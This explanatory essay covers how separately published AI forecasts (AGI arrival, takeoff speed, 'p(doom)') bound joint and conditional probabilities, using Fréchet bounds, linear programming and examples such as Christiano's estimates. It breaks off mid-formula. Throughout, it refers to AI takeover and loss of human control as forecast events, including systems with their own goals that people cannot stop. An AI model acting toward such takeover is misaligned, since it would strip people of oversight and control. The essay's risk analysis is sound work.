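# What separately stated AI forecasts imply about joint beliefs

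## What separate forecasts say and what they leave out

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and takeoff is the passage from AGI to far stronger AI. Researchers, company heads, expert panels and forecasting websites publish these forecasts, usually as probabilities and usually one at a time.

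Readers then combine these forecasts. For example, a forecaster might name 2033 as her best guess for AGI and mention a one in four chance of catastrophe in another interview. She soon has a reputation for expecting AGI by 2033 and a one in four chance of catastrophe by then. She never said this and may not believe it. Whether it follows from her two forecasts depends on information she left out, which elementary probability is enough to identify.

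### How the numbers appear

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a typical arrival forecast, with a milestone, a year and a probability. Forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labor.

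Takeoff forecasts give a length of time instead of a date. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that can do all of a project's coding, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has forecasts of both dates and lengths of time. Its users expected the first general AI system in November 2030, and expected 28.1 months to pass between "weak" AGI and the first superintelligence. These two forecasts can't be added to get a date of early 2033 for superintelligence, because the 28.1 months start from weak AGI, which users expected in September 2027. The forecasts also come from groups of different sizes, since only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the 2030 date.

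Forecasts of catastrophe often leave out even more. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, but gives no year for any of them.

Asking the same people about all three subjects does not solve the problem by itself. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did this for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 170 people in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. For takeoff, the median answers were a 10% chance of far stronger AI within two years of that milestone and 75% within thirty. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

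Each question had its own premise, though. When estimating the date, respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. When forecasting takeoff and outcome, they had to assume that the milestone arrives "at some point", which could be 2025 or 2300. Müller and Bostrom never asked whether an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one, or a fast takeoff more dangerous than a slow one, and nobody can work out the answers from the replies.

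### The table behind two forecasts

Suppose an expert gives 60% to AGI by the end of 2030, 50% to a fast takeoff (one that takes months or a few years) and 20% to an AI catastrophe before 2100. Suppose also, for now, that all three forecasts are unconditional, meaning that each averages over every way the world could go.

Each of her numbers is a marginal probability: the probability of one event taken alone, whatever happens with the others. A joint probability is the probability that two or more events all happen, such as AGI by 2030 and a catastrophe before 2100. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. The notation is P(B|A), for "the probability of B given A", and the link between the three is

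P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Two events make a table with four inner cells, one for each way the pair can turn out. Here it is for the expert's first and third numbers, with *x* for the joint probability that she has not stated:

| | Catastrophe before 2100 | No catastrophe before 2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI by 2030** | *x* | 60% − *x* | 60% |
| **No AGI by 2030** | 20% − *x* | 20% + *x* | 40% |
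| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The marginal probabilities are so called because they are written in the margins of the table. The inner cells are the joint probabilities, which must add up to the totals along each row and column. Her two published numbers fix those totals but leave one inner cell free, since once *x* is set, subtraction gives the other three.

Her published numbers limit *x* to between 0 and 20%, because no cell can be negative. They give no reason to prefer one value in that range over another. The Fréchet bounds, a pair of short formulas, give the possible range for any two marginals.

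She has not said that the two events are independent. Many readers would multiply 60% by 20% to get a 12% probability of both, which is correct only if news of AGI by 2030 would leave her probability of catastrophe at 20%. That is a substantive opinion about AI, and a rather peculiar one for somebody who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe.

Adding the takeoff forecast leaves more of the joint belief undetermined. Three events can turn out in eight ways, each with its own probability. The three marginals and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 100% fix only four of the eight, which leaves four free instead of one.

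Forecasters occasionally state the joint probability too. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the breakdown of his views that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published in 2023. He gave 22% to an AI takeover and 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built. Those two numbers alone allow any overlap from zero to 20%. Christiano put the overlap at 11% and gave the other 9% to deaths from causes such as more destructive war. These figures imply that he thought most humans would die in about half of takeovers and in roughly 12% of the cases without one. The ten-year limit applies to the deaths but not to every takeover, so "about half" may be a little low, but it is close because Christiano has said that almost all of his takeover probability falls within those ten years.

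### Two experts with the same numbers

Suppose Ada and Ben both give a 60% chance to AGI by 2030 and a 20% chance to catastrophe before 2100. Ada thinks catastrophe could happen only if AGI arrives by 2030, before anyone has learned to control it. Ben thinks AGI that early would be manageable, perhaps because the computer chips needed to run huge numbers of copies would still be scarce. He thinks catastrophe could happen only if AGI has not arrived by 2030.

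| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 60% | 60% |
| Catastrophe before 2100 | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 0% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2030 | 33% | 0% |
| Catastrophe, given no AGI by 2030 | 0% | 50% |

Ada's 33% is 20 divided by 60, and Ben's 50% is 20 divided by 40. Each set of beliefs is coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution could produce it. A magazine's table of expert opinion could show identical entries for Ada and Ben, and a reader would reasonably conclude that they agree.

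Ada and Ben disagree about how AGI's arrival would affect the risk of catastrophe. If AGI has arrived by January 2031, Ada's probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 33%, while Ben's falls to zero. If it hasn't, Ada's falls to zero and Ben's rises to 50%. Ada therefore has a strong reason to favor delaying AGI past 2030, at least if a delay that governments impose has the same effect as one that just happens. On the same assumption, Ben would consider delay the worst policy available.

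Their agreement on 20% is an agreement about an average. Anyone's overall probability of catastrophe is a weighted mean of two conditional probabilities, with the chance of each kind of world as the weight:

20% = 60% × P(catastrophe | AGI by 2030) + 40% × P(catastrophe | no AGI by 2030).

Many pairs satisfy this. Ada and Ben hold the two most extreme pairs, and most real forecasters are presumably somewhere between them. A commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* makes a similar point with an example of two party guests who tell each other an average. Both say "seven" and assume they agree, although the figures behind their averages may not overlap. Before the exchange, they at least knew that they didn't know each other's figures.

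Also asking Ada and Ben how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2030 would show how their views differ. An answer of 25% would imply that *x* is 15% (60% of 25%) and that the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% if AGI does not arrive by 2030.

### What "p(doom)" leaves open

So far the events have been clear. In practice, the probability of catastrophe is usually called "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", forum shorthand that reached the newspapers in 2023. It is often unclear which event the term refers to, so a reader cannot even label the columns of the table.

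The most obvious omission is the date. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several things people mean by the term, including that AI kills everyone within five to ten years and that it does so within 80 to 200 years. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the future. A commenter on the essay describes a combination of views in which today's language models will not lead to AGI, but real AGI will be hard to align with human aims when it comes. Someone who thinks this may have a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. Another commenter notes that the date matters less for anyone who expects a sudden takeoff and a quick AI victory, because nearly all the risk then falls within a few years of AGI.

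Even when a forecaster gives a date, later reports can change it or make it unclear. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", which means by about September 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) describes people in the industry warning of extinction "within the decade", which many readers will take to mean before 2030 or so. Hubinger's figure is compatible with almost any smaller probability for 2030.

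King's list also includes the probability of death shortly after AGI, given that AGI arrives, and the same for superintelligence. These probabilities are conditional, but they share a label with the unconditional ones. If the example expert's 20% were her probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2030, her unconditional probability could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how likely she thinks catastrophe is if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

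Another condition concerns what people do about the risk. Christiano put takeover by human-built AI at 15% all things considered, but at around 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. Quoting the higher figure without that condition would misrepresent his overall estimate. Survey wording raises the same difficulty. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date, and got a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of this question with the word "unimpeded" added, and their median was in the 40–60% band. Most of the gap may well come from who chose to attend and from the years between the surveys, but nobody can say how much the added word contributed.

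Forecasts also differ in the outcome they refer to. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) specifies before discussing probability that he means extinction by AI. Scribner notes that others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked forum readers who use the word "doom" how they define it. Only 21 replied, and about 80% of them did not count disempowerment as doom, whereas Grace and colleagues' question groups it with extinction.

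Lists of p(doom) figures mix forecasts of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the definition of doom varies. Christiano's entry, 46%, is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, the broadest outcome in his breakdown. His entry would be 22% if the list used his probability of takeover, and 20%, the same as Yoshua Bengio's, if it used his probability that most humans die.

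Shendruk would reject the whole list. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no data to calculate from. Hinton similarly calls his own estimate a gut feeling. Shendruk's objection is fair if the figures are treated as measurements, but weaker if they are read as reports of what people believe. A better question can improve a vague report of a belief even when better data are unavailable.

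One of King's commenters proposes splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to go further and ask how the numbers would change under different policies, because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% estimate alone about whether any action would change it.

Even a precisely worded question about a single event yields only a marginal probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%. A forecaster who gave 62% to that event and 50% to AGI by 2050 could put the chance of both anywhere from 12% to 50%.

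## The range of joint probabilities that separate numbers allow

If two events have forecasts of 62% and 50%, the probability that both happen is at most 50% because they can't both happen more often than the less likely one does. It is at least 12% because the first event fails to happen in 38% of cases and the second in 50%. Even if those failures never overlap, they cover only 88% of cases, and both events happen in the other 12%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

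### Deriving the bounds

A table leads to the same result. Here are the example expert's forecasts for AGI by 2030 (60%) and a fast takeoff (50%), with *x* for the chance of both:

| | Fast takeoff | No fast takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI by 2030** | *x* | 60% − *x* | 60% |
| **No AGI by 2030** | 50% − *x* | *x* − 10% | 40% |
| **Total** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

No cell can be negative, so *x* must be at least 10% to satisfy the bottom right cell and at most 50% to satisfy the bottom left. The top row only limits *x* to between 0 and 60%, which is a wider range. The expert's joint probability of AGI by 2030 and a fast takeoff is therefore between 10% and 50%.

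With P(A) and P(B) in place of 60% and 50%, the same four conditions become

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

where "max" means the larger of the two quantities in brackets and "min" the smaller.

The bounds for "A or B" follow from these. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the cases with both events twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The larger the overlap, the smaller the chance of at least one event. Putting in the largest and smallest possible overlaps gives

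max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

With *n* events, the chance that all of them happen still can't exceed the smallest of their probabilities. For the floor, add up the chances that each event fails. The chance of at least one failure can't be more than that sum, so the chance of no failure is at least 1 minus the sum:

max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n*) ≤ min(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ)).

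The chance that at least one of the events happens lies between the largest single probability and the sum of all the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is higher.

The expert's third forecast is a 20% chance of catastrophe before 2100. Her three forecasts add up to 130%. They would have to add up to more than 200% to rule out a zero chance of all three events happening. Her chance of all three is therefore between 0 and 20%, and her chance of at least one is between 60% and 100%.

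Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace the floor to the logician Augustus De Morgan, who observed that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. George Boole proved the "and" bounds for any number of events in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). Fréchet published the "and" and "or" bounds together in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). According to Mueller and Pearl, the bounds are named after him partly because he showed that they are the narrowest possible when only the marginal probabilities are known.

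### Why nothing narrower is possible

Her probabilities of 60% for AGI by 2030 and 50% for fast takeoff are compatible with any joint probability from 10% to 50%. Each event can be drawn as a stretch of a line from 0 to 100, as long as its probability, and it happens if a point placed at random on the line lands in that stretch. Suppose AGI by 2030 is the stretch from 0 to 60. If fast takeoff runs from 0 to 50, the two overlap by 50 units. If it runs from 50 to 100, they overlap by only 10. Positions in between give every overlap from 10 to 50.

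Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* explains the bounds with this picture. Mueller and Pearl describe a machine from two centuries ago that physically shows the same thing, the "Demonstrator" of Charles Stanhope, a British politician and inventor. In it, a sheet of red glass slides over a gray wooden slide. The length of the dark red overlap is the lower bound when the two enter from opposite sides and the upper bound when they enter from the same side.

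The line can also represent three events. If all three stretches start at 0, they share the first 20 units and together cover 60, which gives a 20% chance of all three events and a 60% chance of at least one. If fast takeoff is instead at the far end and catastrophe runs from 0 to 20, no point lies in all three stretches and together they cover the whole line, which gives a 0% chance of all three events and a 100% chance of at least one.

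Fréchet proved the general result in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités* (1940). If every combination of outcomes has a probability, with none negative and a total of 100%, the line can be cut into pieces of those lengths, one for each combination. Each event is then the set of pieces in which it happens, so some system of events has exactly those probabilities. Somebody could therefore coherently hold the beliefs in any table that has no negative cells and the right totals.

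Both ends of the range are coherent, but few people would hold the beliefs they require. To reach the 10% floor for AGI by 2030 and a fast takeoff, the expert would have to be certain of a fast takeoff if AGI has not arrived by 2030, and think it only 17% likely if AGI has. To reach the 50% ceiling, she would have to rule out a fast takeoff unless AGI arrives by 2030. A reader may well decide that her real joint probability is far from both ends, but that would rest on a judgement about AI that her two forecasts don't contain.

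### Bounds on conditional probabilities

Dividing the joint bounds by P(A), which the expert has stated, gives the bounds on P(B|A):

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ min(1, P(B) / P(A)).

The joint range of 0 to 20% corresponds to a conditional probability of 0 to 33% for a catastrophe given AGI by 2030. The table lists this and other combinations of her three forecasts that readers might want.

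| What a reader might want to know | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 and fast takeoff | 10% | 50% |
| AGI by 2030 and catastrophe | 0% | 20% |
| Fast takeoff and catastrophe | 0% | 20% |
| All three | 0% | 20% |
| At least one of the three | 60% | 100% |
| Fast takeoff, given AGI by 2030 | 17% | 83% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2030 | 0% | 33% |
| Catastrophe, given fast takeoff | 0% | 40% |
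| AGI by 2030, given catastrophe | 0% | 100% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2030 and fast takeoff | 0% | 100% |

Some of these ranges are informative. A journalist would be wrong to write that the expert thinks AGI by 2030 would probably end in catastrophe, because the expert can't coherently put that probability above 33%. But her numbers don't rule out that she thinks catastrophe is certain if AGI comes by 2030 and takeoff is fast. She may give AGI by 2030 with a fast takeoff a probability of only 10%, which could fall entirely within her 20% for catastrophe.

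### When the bounds are tight

The joint probability of two events has a floor above zero only if their separate probabilities add up to more than 100%. Someone who gives 90% to each of two events must give between 80% and 90% to both happening, so a reader who combines them can't be far off. For someone who gives catastrophe a 20% probability, the floor is zero for catastrophe together with any event she considers no more than 80% likely. Most published estimates of catastrophe are about 20% or lower, so readers can almost never tell from the separate probabilities alone that a forecaster expects a catastrophe to coincide with something else.

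The width of the range between floor and ceiling equals the smallest of the four totals in the margins of the table. For AGI by 2030 and a fast takeoff, those totals are 60%, 40%, 50% and 50%, so the range is 40 points wide. The range is widest, at 50 points, when both forecasts are 50%. As Mueller and Pearl point out, it shrinks almost to zero when either forecast is close to 0 or 100%. If Roman Yampolskiy, whose probability of doom is 99.9%, also gave 60% to AGI by 2030, his joint probability for the two would have to be between 59.9% and 60%.

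Even a narrow range can include very different joint beliefs. The range for AGI by 2030 and catastrophe is only 20 percentage points wide, but Ada and Ben are at opposite ends of it.

The minimum joint probability also falls quickly as events are added. If three events each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is at least 70%. With ten such events, it could be zero, because the ten 10% chances of failure add up to 100% if no two failures occur together.

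Subtracting one probability from another gives only a lower bound on the chance that the first event happens without the second. Mueller and Pearl give the example of an advertising experiment in which 20% of customers would buy after seeing one advertisement and 45% after seeing another. At least 25% of customers would buy after the second but not after the first, and the share could be as high as 45% because the two advertisements could appeal to different people. Similarly, the expert's 60% for AGI by 2030 and 50% for a fast takeoff imply a chance of between 10% and 50% of AGI by 2030 without a fast takeoff.

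### What multiplying assumes

Multiplying the expert's three forecasts (60% × 50% × 20%) gives 6%, which is within the range of 0 to 20%. This is the correct joint probability if the events are independent.

Independence is an even larger assumption with three events than with two, because it fixes all four of the numbers that the expert's marginals leave open. The joint probability of each of the three pairs, and of all three events together, must equal the product of the marginals. The expert would also have to keep her 50% for a fast takeoff after learning that AGI had arrived by 2030, and her 20% for catastrophe after learning both that AGI had arrived by 2030 and that takeoff had been fast.

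In 1940, Fréchet called independence "si commode mais si étroite" (so convenient but so narrow). One of his examples shows how large an error assuming independence can cause when two events share a cause. Suppose a cause with a probability of 1/4 would produce both events, and each event also has a 1/24 chance of happening alone. Each event then has a probability of 7/24, or about 29%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an 8.5% chance that both happen, but the true figure is 25%.

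The events in AI forecasts could share many causes, such as investment, the supply of computer chips, the difficulty of the remaining research problems and how carefully companies proceed. Suppose the expert's three forecasts all depend on whether AI will soon be able to do most AI research, which she considers 50% likely, and that if she knew the answer, she would regard the three events as independent.

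| | AI soon does most AI research | It does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Catastrophe before 2100 | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 25.2% | 0.3% | 12.75% |

The first three figures in the last column are the ones she published. Her probability for all three events is nearly 13%, more than twice the product of those figures, although she never assumed that any of the events causes another. Her uncertainty about something that affects all three is enough to produce the difference.

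A common cause can also lower the joint probability. Somebody might think that AGI could arrive by 2030 only if companies buy so many chips that few are left to speed up the takeoff. Early AGI would then make a fast takeoff less likely, and that person's probability for both would be below the 30% that multiplying gives. So a reader who multiplies the two probabilities can't assume that the result is too low.

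Multiplying the probabilities is defensible when nothing else is known. Among joint distributions with the expert's marginals, the independent one has the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so in one sense it assumes the least. A reader may therefore be justified in using the 6% as a provisional estimate, but not in attributing it to the expert, who presumably has views on how early AGI would affect takeoff and the risk of catastrophe. The reader usually has such views too, and they are a better basis for an estimate than assuming independence. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of a long chain of events repeats that assumption for each event added.

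### Adding other things the expert believes

The Fréchet formulas use only the marginals. If the expert reveals anything more, the range may narrow. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints, can find the new limits. The logician Theodore Hailperin put the problem in this form in 1965. *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999) sets out the method as follows.

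We can find the range by listing every "possible world", meaning every combination of the events happening or not, and giving each an unknown probability. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 100%. Each of the expert's forecasts adds an equation. For example, the probabilities of the worlds with AGI by 2030 must add up to 60%. The range runs from the smallest to the largest total probability that the worlds in question can have under these constraints. Boros notes in *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds* that Hailperin showed these bounds are sharp, meaning that some assignment of probabilities to the worlds reaches each end.

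Suppose the expert adds that she would put catastrophe at 35% if AGI arrives by 2030 and takeoff is fast. Two of the eight worlds have both early AGI and a fast takeoff, and under the new equation the one with a catastrophe has 35% of their combined probability. That combined probability can still be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so her chance of all three events is between 3.5% and 17.5%, instead of between 0% and 20%. The table shows one solution at each end of the new range.

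| AGI by 2030 | Fast takeoff | Catastrophe | At the lowest | At the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6.5% | 32.5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16.5% | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 33.5% | 10% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 40% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 0% | 2.5% |
| No | No | No | 0% | 37.5% |

Both columns add up to 100% and match all four of her numbers. They differ mainly in whether early AGI and a fast takeoff go together, so that is the next thing to ask her. If she gave a 70% chance of a fast takeoff given AGI by 2030, the first two rows would add up to 42%, and her probability for all three events would be exactly 14.7%.

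The answer to a different question might have narrowed the range less. If she had said only that catastrophe was 25% likely given AGI by 2030, without mentioning takeoff, the probability of all three could have been anywhere from 0 to 15%.

She can also narrow the range without giving a number. Hansen and colleagues allow constraints that only say which of two probabilities is larger. Suppose she thinks AGI by 2030 would not lower the probability of a fast takeoff from her overall 50%, and that the two together would not lower the probability of a catastrophe from her overall 20%. Her probability of early AGI and a fast takeoff is then at least 30%, and her probability of all three is between 6% and 20%. The 6% is the product of her three separate probabilities, so a reader who took the product as her best estimate would be choosing the lowest value consistent with her views.

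The same method works for forecasts given as ranges, with two inequalities in place of each equation. Even a little vagueness can lower the minimum joint probability to zero. If the expert had given 50–70% for AGI by 2030, her probability of both AGI by then and a fast takeoff could be anything from 0 to 50%.

Bounding a conditional probability takes an extra step when the probability of the condition is unknown, because the target is then one unknown divided by another. Hansen and colleagues rescale all the unknowns so that those making up the condition sum to 1, which turns the problem back into an ordinary linear program. Porta Mana's *Pinference* (2025), a free R package, calculates bounds for both conditional and unconditional probabilities. Its guide, *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, includes an example from Hailperin. If a hypothesis is 70% likely given one piece of evidence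 and 80% likely given another, its probability given both can be anything from 0 to 100%. Likewise, a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 70% if AGI comes early and 80% if takeoff is fast is not committed to a high probability of catastrophe if both happen. The cases where both happen may be only a small part of each group, and they may be the ones without a catastrophe.

The number of worlds doubles with each added event, from eight for three events to 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. To avoid listing them all, Hansen and colleagues start with a small set of worlds, solve the problem, search for a missing world that would improve the answer, add it, and repeat until no such world is left. By 1999 this method could handle a few hundred statements.

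Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, in *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, accept slightly wider bounds in return for a smaller problem. For ten events, their method needs 371 unknowns instead of 1,023 to bound the chance that at least one happens. It uses the probability that both events in each pair happen, as well as the marginals. In one of their test cases, with six events, the marginals add up to more than 200%, so on their own they allow a chance as high as 100%. Adding the pairs puts the chance between 78.9% and 85.5%. Most debates about AI involve only three or four events, so the full list of worlds is short enough to use without these shortcuts.

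Sometimes the program has no solution, which means that the forecasts contradict one another. If the expert put catastrophe at 40% given AGI by 2030, her forecasts would imply a 24% chance of both, which is more than her 20% for catastrophe overall. Hansen and colleagues note that such conflicts are not uncommon when different experts supply different parts of a model, and they suggest either widening the stated probabilities by as little as possible or dropping as few statements as possible. Readers who assemble a view from several interviews should expect conflicts too. The expert could raise her overall probability of catastrophe to 24%, lower the conditional one to 33%, or lower her probability of AGI by 2030 to 50%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these changes, and her forecasts may not conflict at all if she gave one of the numbers on a condition that the reader missed.

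## Logical links between events and conditions attached to the numbers

A reader who knows how two events are related can often narrow the range without asking the forecaster for another number. Suppose the catastrophe could come only from AGI. Every world with the catastrophe is then also a world with AGI, so one inner cell of the table must be zero. The example expert gives 20% to a catastrophe before 2100. If she also gives 90% to AGI before 2100, no unknowns are left:

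| | Catastrophe before 2100 | No catastrophe before 2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI before 2100** | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| **No AGI before 2100** | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The joint probability equals the probability of catastrophe, and the conditional probability is a simple ratio:

P(catastrophe | AGI) = P(catastrophe) / P(AGI) = 20% / 90% ≈ 22%.

Without the link, her two forecasts would have been consistent with any joint probability from 11% to 22%. When one event requires the other, the joint probability always equals the Fréchet ceiling. The link also provides a coherence check, because the catastrophe can't be more probable than the AGI it requires.

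The denominator of the ratio has to include any AGI that could lead to the catastrophe. A catastrophe in 2080 would need AGI by 2080, not by 2030, so the expert's 60% for AGI by 2030 can't be the denominator. Even so, the fact that the catastrophe requires AGI can rule out some beliefs about early AGI. AGI by 2030 and a catastrophe before 2100 both imply AGI before 2100. If AGI before 2100 has a probability of 90%, the 60% for early AGI and the 20% for catastrophe can fit within it without overlapping, so their joint probability can be zero. If it has a probability of only 70%, the two must overlap by at least 10 percentage points. Ben, who thinks catastrophe could happen only if AGI has not arrived by 2030, would then be contradicting himself, because AGI between 2030 and 2100 would have a probability of 10%, which can't account for a 20% risk.

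Subtraction is also exact when one event includes another. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay contest on AI, gives about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI and about a 12% chance of one from any AGI-related cause. The second event includes the first, so the essay subtracts and gets 6% for all the other causes. This is right if both numbers have the same condition. The essay states the 6% on the condition that AGI arrives by 2070 but calls the 12% "overall". Presumably the condition applies to both. If it applied only to the 6%, and AGI by 2070 were 80% likely, the 12% would become 15% given AGI (12% divided by 80%), and the other causes would account for 9%.

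### Definitions that break the link

Whether a catastrophe requires AGI depends on what the forecaster counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, as well as systems escaping human control. Designing a biological weapon with AI might not require AGI. An event that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage requires even less advanced AI. Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents about "future AI advances", so each respondent had to decide whether weaker AI counted.

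Suppose 5 of the expert's 20 percentage points come from the possibility of a pandemic that terrorists design with weaker AI and that ends civilization before anyone builds AGI. Her joint probability of AGI and catastrophe is then 15%, and her probability of catastrophe given AGI is 17%, not 22%.

The error can be much larger for someone who doubts that AGI is coming. Suppose a sceptic gives 10% to AGI before 2100 and 6% to an AI catastrophe. A reader who assumes that the catastrophe requires AGI would conclude that the sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 60%. If 5 of the 6 percentage points are for catastrophes caused by weaker AI in worlds without AGI, the sceptic's actual probability of catastrophe given AGI is 10%.

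Phrases that sound more specific than "doom" can be just as broad. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of "loss of control" by how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, and how hard it is to interrupt. Anyone who expects an AI takeover expects a loss of control, but someone could think that a mild, temporary loss of control is very likely and that a takeover is almost impossible.

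Nesting also limits what readers can conclude from a list of different people's numbers. Axios cites Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" alongside Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for human extinction within a decade. Extinction would surely count as things going really badly, so Amodei's probability of extinction is at most 25%. It could be lower, and he may well consider extinction less likely than Hubinger does.

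The term "AGI" causes the same problem on the other side of the ratio. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarizes two forecasts by the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Either could appear in a list of "AGI forecasts", but he would seem to expect AGI much sooner if the list used the first.

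If full automation requires AI that outperforms every expert, Erdil must give such AI at least a 50% chance by 2040, and he may give it far more. If he also published a probability of catastrophe by 2040 from a danger that arises only once such AI exists, dividing that probability by 50% would give only an upper limit on his probability of catastrophe given such AI, because his probability of such AI could be higher than 50%.

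Even people who have the same AI system in mind may be forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that "timelines" can refer to, including the development of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. If a visible takeover happened by 2030, human decisions would also have stopped mattering by then, so a forecaster can't coherently give the takeover a higher probability by that date. But human decisions could stop mattering years before anybody noticed, so the two probabilities could be far apart.

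### Conditions in the wording

A forecast that assumes something is a conditional probability, even if the assumption is only a few words, such as the common "assuming no slowdown". A probability of takeover given on that assumption leaves out the worlds with a slowdown, so combining it with an unconditional forecast is an error.

One follow-up question is often enough to find out whether a forecast is conditional. Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he expected humanity to lose 10% or 20% of its potential to AI misalignment. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether he was assuming that efforts to align AI had failed. Christiano said that he meant the figure "unconditionally", and that if alignment failed as badly as possible, the loss would be close to 100%. A listener who had applied the 10% or 20% to that case would have underestimated the loss he expected by a factor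 of about five to ten.

### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, and two months later he gave several widely reported forecasts, some with conditions and some without. Three one-year forecasts come from a podcast interview published on November 16, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). A fourth forecast, for three years, comes from a lecture he gave in Toronto a week earlier, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length.

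| Christiano's words | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover within a year | None |
| "significantly more than a 10% risk" | AI takeover within a year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| "maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence within a year | "if we do not slow" |
| "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible |

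In the lecture, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano's 1/3 chance of superintelligence within the year applies only if developers don't slow down. His 10% chance of takeover is an average over worlds where they slow down and worlds where they don't, which is why he could go on to give a higher risk for full speed. Dividing the 10% by the 1/3 gives 30%, but this is therefore not his probability of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year.

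The 30% does have a use as a floor, if two assumptions hold. Suppose a takeover within the year would need superintelligence within the year. Then

P(takeover | superintelligence) = 10% / P(superintelligence),

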